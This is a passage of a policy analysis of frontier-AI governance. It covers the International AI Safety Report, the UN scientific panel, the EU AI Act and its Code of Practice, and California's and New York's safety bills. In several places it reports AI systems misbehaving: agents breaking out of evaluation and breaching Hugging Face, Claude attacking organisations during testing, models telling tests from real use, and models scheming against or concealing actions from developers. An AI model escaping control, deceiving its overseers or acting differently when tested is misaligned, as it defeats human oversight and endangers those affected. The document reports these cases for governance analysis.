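At Bletchley, ministers agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI before the next summit. Clifford told MPs that the UN's climate panel had inspired the idea, although he was careful not to press the comparison. He called it an achievement for Britain to have persuaded Bengio, who was already on the British taskforce's advisory board, to chair the work. Governments would nominate outside experts, mostly academics, so that all the countries could take part equally. Britain's technology department would provide a small secretariat.

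The British government chose the chair and housed the staff, so the group looks like one of Dunlop's governmental communities. But Bengio and the writers had full discretion over the content, and they made no policy recommendations.

They released an interim version for Seoul and the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. By Bommasani's count, 96 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the UN. The writers judged studies by their originality, their impact, and how openly they described their methods, limitations and opposing views, but did not require peer review. They could hardly have covered a field that publishes mostly in preprints if they had. As a result, the report relies on the same lightly checked literature that Navaie found in his sample of alignment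 papers.

The first edition sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption to the labour market. Where the experts disagreed, it gave the range of their opinions rather than a majority or compromise view. It reported that experts broadly agreed that the models of the day could not cause loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This was a fair way to handle a contested belief. It also kept loss of control in front of ministers in a document that their own nominees had helped to prepare. A claim of consensus could not have done this, because too many of the nominees would have objected.

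The International AI Safety Report also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments may waste effort on risks that turn out to be small if they act early, but they may be unprepared if they wait for proof.

The second edition came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts and a narrower focus on risks from the most capable models. It found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes test results harder to trust. The United States had supported the first edition but did not back this one. About two weeks later, the governments in Delhi adopted a declaration that does not mention the report.

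That fell far short of what leaders had said in Seoul, where they planned to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies. Researchers have received the report more favorably. Bommasani calls it the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy and wants it to keep that role.

In Pielke's terms, the report is the work of an honest broker, since it lays out evidence and leaves the choice to governments. But Bengio, its chair, is also an issue advocate who backed the October 2025 letter on superintelligence. One person can do both jobs honestly, and the range of views in the report suggests that he did not impose his own. Still, his advocacy gives governments that dislike the findings an easy reason to dismiss them.

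### A panel at the United Nations

The UN had begun its own work on AI separately from the summits. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which included plans for a scientific panel, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up the panel. The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel's members chose Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

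Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the panel's problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments need scientific assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need to be free of political influence to be credible, and a panel that gets this balance wrong loses its authority.

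The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven domains, ranging from the economy and human rights to child safety, so catastrophic risk shares space with many more topics than in Bengio's other report. Yet the central problem the panel identified was that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, which is close to the evidence dilemma of January 2025. The members also estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

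Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the panel's definition of AI. He traced definitions in major policy documents from 2019 onwards and argued that the panel's version, like others before it, pushed the people who design and train AI further out of view. He considered this a political choice made to seem neutral, and thought governments would copy it. His criticism is an example of co-production, since a definition that scientists write for a report can later determine whom a law holds responsible. The criticism also applies to much of the safety literature, where "the system" is often the subject of the sentence. But Salvaggio acknowledged that the panel did describe design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

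In the OpenAI incident a few weeks later, agents under evaluation broke out and breached Hugging Face. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and released an unedited version on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long said could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

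The panel drew the immediate lesson that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its deeper worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

### Who can speak for the science?

Bommasani argues that no institution yet forms a scientific consensus on AI policy. Universities and companies produce evidence and the *International AI Safety Report* synthesises it, but in his view there is no established process for reaching agreement on what the evidence means. The summits cannot produce that agreement because their discussions are too general and too caught up in geopolitics, as the two vice presidents' speeches showed. Bengio's team cannot easily take on the task either, because the synthesis alone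 occupies more than a hundred people for months. Bommasani wrote before the UN set up its panel. In a later note, he said that the panel's function was unclear and that hostile remarks by President Trump might endanger its role.

Bommasani's own candidate is NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. A consensus has to be legitimate, meaning that the relevant experts can easily take part, and credible, meaning that it rests on evidence rather than outside pressure. NeurIPS does well on legitimacy. On credibility, Bommasani concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry money, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules could deal with this.

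The proposal would be risky for the safety community. The University College London survey suggests that a consensus of the whole profession might leave out loss of control or mention it only as a minority view. But if the profession did endorse the concern, governments would find it much harder to attribute it to a small network of like-minded people. Bengio's report avoids the risk by recording the disagreement.

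Such reports did not hold governments' attention at the summits, and in Delhi governments ignored a two-week-old new edition. But the reports did preserve a set of explanations, a group of people who knew the evidence and, at the UN, a mandate to publish. In 2025, Whittlestone had advised the community to prepare for this situation. She expected political interest to rise and fall, thought an accident might revive it, and wanted proposals ready when it did. When the accident came, the panel took only about two months to present an explanation to the General Assembly.

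Governments might have reached the same explanation without the UN panel. OpenAI had itself disclosed the breach, the story was already in the news, and in November Burnham quoted his own country's institute rather than the UN. In Washington, Trump turned to company executives and an intelligence chief. The panel probably matters more to the many countries that have no institute of their own.

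## The European Union: rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Neither Britain nor the US federal government has a comparable law. Safety groups asked for duties of this kind in 2022, so the Act is the binding rule they are most likely to have brought about. But digital rights groups, small firms and copyright holders also wanted rules for these models, and the success of ChatGPT would probably have forced legislators to deal with the models anyway.

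### A law about uses

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, in a draft that sorted AI by what people use it for. The draft would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and regulated "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It had no rules for models without a single intended use. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before, could rank applicants or write adverts. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) described the later efforts to add rules for such models as fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

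Two groups concerned with catastrophic risk responded that August. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) urged the Commission to account for AI's future risks as well as its present ones. Existential risk researchers at Cambridge, including Jess Whittlestone, Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, broadly welcomed the proposal (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*).

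In November 2021 Slovenia chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. It added an article on "general purpose AI systems" to the draft AI Act. The article largely exempted their developers. A company that built a regulated product on someone else's model would have been responsible for the whole product, including the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed replacement articles the following May. These would have required developers to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and have an outside body assess their systems before release. The institute argued that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products, and that small European firms could not vouch for systems that American companies had built. It took the second argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. The paper's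 examples of harm included anti-Muslim bias and a chatbot that had encouraged suicide.

The paper discusses product safety and unfair burdens but doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Its remark that these systems often surprise their own developers comes closest to the safety community's causal beliefs. The institute's staff may have chosen arguments that suited their audience, but an official persuaded by the paper would not have learned about loss of control from it.

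Those arguments also made it easy for the Future of Life Institute to find allies. In October 2022 it published a letter in which ten organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, asked for developers to have duties to meet before releasing their models (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). Sabatier would call this an advocacy coalition, though its members agreed on one policy more than on core beliefs.

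On 6 December 2022 the Council adopted a position that reversed the Slovenian exemption. General-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so its release cannot explain a text that diplomats had spent months drafting. The Council's position is the best evidence that the early advocates made a difference, but it doesn't show which of them did, and many governments had sent in comments of their own. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had also suggested a version of one of the institute's recommendations, but nothing shows where he got it.

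### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT "caught European policymakers off-guard", according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), and led them to create a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI. Safety advocates added to the pressure. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In April, twelve members of Parliament working on the AI Act replied publicly. They called some of the letter's claims alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI within the Act.

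Their reply is the closest evidence in the European record to what Haas's third step requires. But they were already negotiating the law, and the letter was not their only concern. In an expert statement to the German parliament, Muller mentioned several open letters alongside an Italian data protection investigation of ChatGPT.

AI ethics researchers also wanted the Act to cover these models. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, and Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, helped write AI Now's April 2023 brief, *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. More than 50 people and institutions signed it. Copyright holders wanted to know whether companies had trained models on their work.

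Parliament's position of June 2023 gave each of these groups something. It set out duties for developers of every "foundation model", which it defined by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks (quoted in Verfassungsblog 2023). Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Those whose models generated content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

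The safety community had meanwhile changed its argument. In July, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opened the Future of Life Institute's case for the final negotiations with warnings from AI pioneers about advanced systems. Such warnings had become respectable since the institute's paper of May 2022, which suggests that the argument benefited from the change in mood at least as much as it contributed to that change.

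| Text | Rules for general-purpose models |
| --- | --- |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None of their own |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Developers largely exempt |
| Council position, December 2022 | Adapted high-risk requirements, if people might put the system to a high-risk use |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Risk reduction for every foundation model, and a copyright summary for generative ones |
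| Final deal, December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for nearly all, and risk duties for models with "systemic risk" |

### France, Germany and Italy resist

Technology companies had far more access to the negotiators than any safety group. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 66 percent of the meetings members of Parliament held about the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86 percent of those held by senior Commission officials. Meta sent governments 134 pages of proposed changes.

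European firms probably mattered more in the last months, because governments saw them as national champions. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised and held shares in the French AI company Mistral, helped start an open letter that 150 European companies signed. The letter warned that the Act "would jeopardise Europe’s competitiveness and technological sovereignty" (quoted in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*). Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German company Aleph Alpha, met the whole German cabinet at its August retreat, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

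In November France, Germany and Italy, the three largest economies in the EU, proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Their support made the proposal a credible alternative for Haas's fourth step.

Negotiators rejected it in a 36-hour session that ended on 8 December. Under the deal, almost all developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a threshold, must also test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. National governments approved the text despite some pressure to reopen it, and Parliament followed on 13 March 2024 (International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models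 in the EU AI Act*).

Corporate Europe Observatory nonetheless judged the three governments' resistance "largely successful". The governments did win a concession, since the heaviest duties now applied only to a few very large models, whereas Parliament had wanted them to apply to every foundation model. But the Act still contains binding duties, which the governments had opposed.

### Would the Act have covered these models anyway?

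The EU would probably have regulated general-purpose models even without the safety community. Rights groups, ethics researchers and copyright holders all wanted rules, and Parliament was determined to pass them. Once ChatGPT had become the best-known AI product, it was also hard to defend an AI law that did not cover it. Kingdon's account of policy change fits well, because the Act was already open for amendment when the problem became urgent, and proposals were ready.

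The evidence of safety researchers' influence is stronger for the Act's description of systemic risk. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, cites "international approaches" and repeats the phrase "unintended issues of control" from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had agreed five weeks before the deal on the Act. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves. Neither idea appears in the early proposals of the Council or Parliament, and neither Mistral nor the music industry had any reason to ask for them.

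This evidence is unusually direct, but it also shows the limits of the safety community's influence. The phrase reached the Act through a declaration that governments had signed, so European officials may have copied an accepted formula without examining the argument behind it. A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty, and this one also lists discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Someone still had to decide which risks developers must look for.

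### The people who wrote the Code

The Act left that decision largely to a Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Other companies must show compliance in another way.

In September 2024 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. The process had nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. The leaders of the working group on transparency and copyright included the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert and Rishi Bommasani, who later proposed NeurIPS as a venue for scientific consensus.

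The other three groups wrote the rules on systemic risk, and several of their leaders came from the safety community. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards while also chairing the *International AI Safety Report*. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, that report's lead writer, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the British technology secretary in 2023. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance, with Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI as a vice-chair. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment.

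AI safety researchers had advised officials or run tests in Britain and Washington. In the European Union, they wrote the text that a regulator would use to judge companies, drawing partly on safety policies the companies had already published.

They produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code came out on 10 July 2025. The most disputed change concerned discrimination. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess, but the third moved it to a list of risks they might consider. The final text names four risks that developers must always assess:

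- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so at least one developer found the rules on catastrophic risk easier to accept than those on copyright.

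### Two complaints about the Code

Critics of the industry complained that it had weakened the Code from inside the process. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on" (Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*). In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) repeat the charge that successive drafts diluted the Code until protections for human rights became optional. Several legislators who had negotiated the Act similarly objected in March 2025 that a code could not narrow a law they had passed.

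The drafters gave a general answer in the introduction to the March draft, writing that they had reviewed the feedback thoroughly and refined the measures "while maintaining the Code’s Objectives", and that they would use comments from a survey, working group meetings and workshops with providers (Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). By citing the workshops, they partly conceded the point about access, since civil society had no equivalent. The workshops were useful because only the developers could explain how they test their models, but the developers could also use them to argue for lighter rules.

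The final text partly addressed the complaint about rights by requiring developers to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when they look for systemic risks beyond the four named risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise, but finds that those four mostly reflect traditional AI safety concerns and barely touch on fundamental rights.

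That finding supports the opposite complaint, that safety specialists used the Code to put speculative dangers ahead of known ones. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a more thoughtful criticism. It points out Bengio's two roles and argues that safety depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on the model. On this view, a hospital or a police force could still make unsafe use of a model that had passed every test for dangerous abilities.

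The choice of the four risks is the clearest sign of expert influence in the European case. The drafters could cite Recital 110 for loss of control, but the same recital mentions discrimination, so the Act did not require them to treat the two differently. They could also have used other meanings of "systemic risk". The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, already counted harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* uses the term for the concentration of power in a few companies and the spread of uniform ideas. A group led by rights lawyers or competition economists would probably have written a different list.

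The companies may have helped shape the list. They gained from a shorter one, and many of them already tested for weapons and cyber risks, whereas assessing discrimination across a whole continent would have been new and expensive. Both complaints could therefore be true, since industry pressure may have shortened the list while the chairs' beliefs decided what stayed on it. We can't separate the two influences using the drafting record, although it is hard to explain by industry pressure alone why loss of control stayed on the list.

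### The AI Office begins to enforce

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect a week earlier, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change that date. The rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission had not planned in 2021, therefore became enforceable well before the high-risk rules at the centre of its original design.

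The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the companies whose work it checks employ thousands.

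The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The office's first use of its powers therefore also benefited copyright holders, whose demands had little to do with catastrophic risk.

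Safety researchers have taken official posts connected to the AI Office. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who signed the Cambridge submission in 2021, now chairs the Act's Scientific Panel, which can formally alert the office to a systemic risk. Its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has directed The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 a separate body, the Act's Advisory Forum, chose a rights advocate, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as one of its two chairs. Uuk was the contact for the Future of Life Institute's 2022 proposals, and the institute publishes his newsletter.

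The summer's escapes gave the office its first hard case, as it had to deal with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. OpenAI had also failed to report an incident in May, although the Act required it to. The Commission maintains that developers must control systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market.

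His objection is central to what safety researchers wanted from the law. They fear that a model may escape before anyone sells it, and the Act exempts research. The Code addresses this fear better than the Act does. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Code covers sources of risk such as models that keep learning or that collude with other AI systems. But it cannot extend the Act to the research that the Act exempts.

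In October the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as a first test of the rules. In November The Future Society and two other groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act, up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the means to verify what companies report, since the strictest duties still depend on the developers' own declarations.

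By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

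## California and New York: safety researchers as sponsors of bills

On 29 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill that a safety organisation had sponsored. Exactly a year later, he signed a weaker bill, after a panel of experts he had chosen reported on the subject. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Newsom's decisions differed mainly because the second bill required much less of companies. Experts may also have had more influence when a governor asked for their assessment than when they campaigned for a bill.

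### What SB 1047 would have required

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and its sponsors are the outside organisations that propose and lobby for it. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the group that organised the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

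The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in Biden's order, and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered new models that a company made by giving a covered model a large amount of further training. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model that acted with little human oversight. Developers would have had to:

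- secure a model, publish a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, all before training began
- test it before release, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that just met the cost threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

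The first version of SB 1047 was stricter. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, it relied on a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. In August, after objections from Anthropic and other companies, Wiener replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". He also limited fines mostly to cases of harm or imminent danger. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI*, a nine-member board inside an existing agency replaced the proposed state agency for frontier models. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

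### Why the experts disagreed

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both supported SB 1047. They argued that if a model could cause a catastrophe, a law that took effect only after the first one would come too late, and that AI companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required.

Two equally prominent computer scientists opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who led the creation of the ImageNet image database, argued in Fortune that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She also thought the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing models openly, which would hurt the university researchers who depend on those models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying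 technology. He compared the technology to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought it made no sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb.

The final text met only some of these objections. The shutdown duty applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled, so a company would not have had to recall copies that other people had downloaded. But the developer would still have had to take reasonable care that other people's modified versions would not cause critical harm, unless those people had spent enough on further training to count as developers themselves. Li's worry about liability was therefore fair, at least for companies that release their models' weights.

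The two sides disagreed mainly over a causal belief about how AI becomes dangerous. Ng's analogy works if AI is dangerous only when someone puts it to a dangerous use. Safety researchers fear that a model could escape before anyone has built a product with it, and rules about products would not prevent that. Newsom could not settle the question by deferring to experts, because eminent experts disagreed. Cross's review found that experts are more persuasive when their rivals are less united, and here the rivals included well-known academics and most of the large companies.

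Both sides also had commercial ties. Li had recently co-founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that fought the bill. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems. He gave up his stake after critics pointed out that the bill might bring the company business.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill with 48 votes in favour, but Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state should leave national security risks to Washington. He objected to the bill's design. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, he argued, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. It also applied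 strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based more firmly on evidence about how AI's capabilities were developing.

These objections do not fit together well, because if small models may be just as dangerous, the law should cover more developers, while his complaint about basic functions was a reason to ask less of them. Newsom also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors used the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto set back responsible AI development around the world. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

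### The governor's own experts

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that experts would help the state develop safeguards. He chose three people to lead the work: Li, the bill's best-known academic opponent; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. None of them was a prominent supporter of the bill. This selection made the group one of Dunlop's governmental communities.

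Safety researchers played a smaller part in the work. Bengio, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Helen Toner of CSET reviewed a draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical about catastrophic risk. Deborah Raji, who had criticised the safety network's influence in Washington, was in the writing group.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It accepted the "evidence dilemma" described in Bengio's international report and proposed two ways to deal with it.

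The group began by accepting historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, alongside harms that had already happened. It argued that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. Its historical examples included tobacco and oil companies, which had understood the dangers of their products while publicly stressing uncertainty. Another was the Morris worm of 1988, a program that infected 5 to 10 percent of the computers on the internet within a day, years after researchers had begun warning about security. These comparisons support early action, but the group had selected cases in which the warnings turned out to be right, and a fair test would also include false alarms.

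Their other proposal was to adopt rules that would produce evidence. The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders be able to evaluate models without fear of legal action. A legislator who doubts that AI could escape human control can support all of this, because the reports would help show whether the doubt is justified. The group's approach therefore let people agree on a policy without agreeing on the causal beliefs that had divided Li from Bengio.

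The group also revised its assessment between the March 2025 draft and the final version in June, concluding that the evidence for both weapons risks and loss of control had grown.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the working group published its final report, he added rules on transparency and incident reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said the bill was meant to implement the group's recommendations and matched most of its provisions to passages in the report.

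The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) borrows sentences from the working group. The group had named three "key instruments to increase transparency": whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The law's findings repeat that sentence but leave out third-party evaluations. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement in the last weeks to meet opponents' concerns.

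| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general ban, but large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks |
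| Transparency | Published safety protocol and yearly outside audit | Published framework and a report on each new model, without audits |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
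| Fines | Up to 10 percent of training compute costs, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |

The final changes also reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. A company with revenue above $500 million can easily afford a $1 million fine, so the law relies mostly on publicity and companies' reluctance to break their published promises.

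Although SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, it is more explicit about loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. The Assembly committee's analysis cited a textbook by Hendrycks, the extinction statement, and studies in which models schemed against their developers. This is good evidence that the safety community's arguments reached the legislature, since a trade association or consumer group would have had little reason to cite them.

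But SB 53's duty to report incidents does not match the concern. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception of the developer also counts, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents apparently hurt nobody when they escaped in July 2026, so it is unclear whether SB 53 required a report. SB 1047 would probably have required one within 72 hours, because it covered autonomous behaviour that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm occurred.

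### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Hinton and Bengio supported. That version resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it. In New York, the governor and legislators can agree on changes to a bill after it has passed, a process called chapter amendments (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Hochul objected that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier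 AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the legislators' wish for stronger safeguards.

The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. It replaced a test based on computing costs with one based on revenue of $500 million, and cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no equivalent office, so New York's law could become stricter than California's without another legislative vote.

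### Better advice or a weaker bill?

The working group's report helped SB 53 pass. Anthropic cited it when endorsing the bill, and business groups cited it when asking for amendments, so both sides accepted its authority. SB 53 received 59 votes in the Assembly, up from 48 for SB 1047, whose sponsors had no such report.

But most of the people who wrote the working group's report had not been involved in sponsoring the failed SB 1047, so the two bills do not show the same experts succeeding in a new role. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another safety group, replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm. Most of SB 53's main ideas had also been in SB 1047, including published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster. The working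 group gave legislators a reason to keep them.

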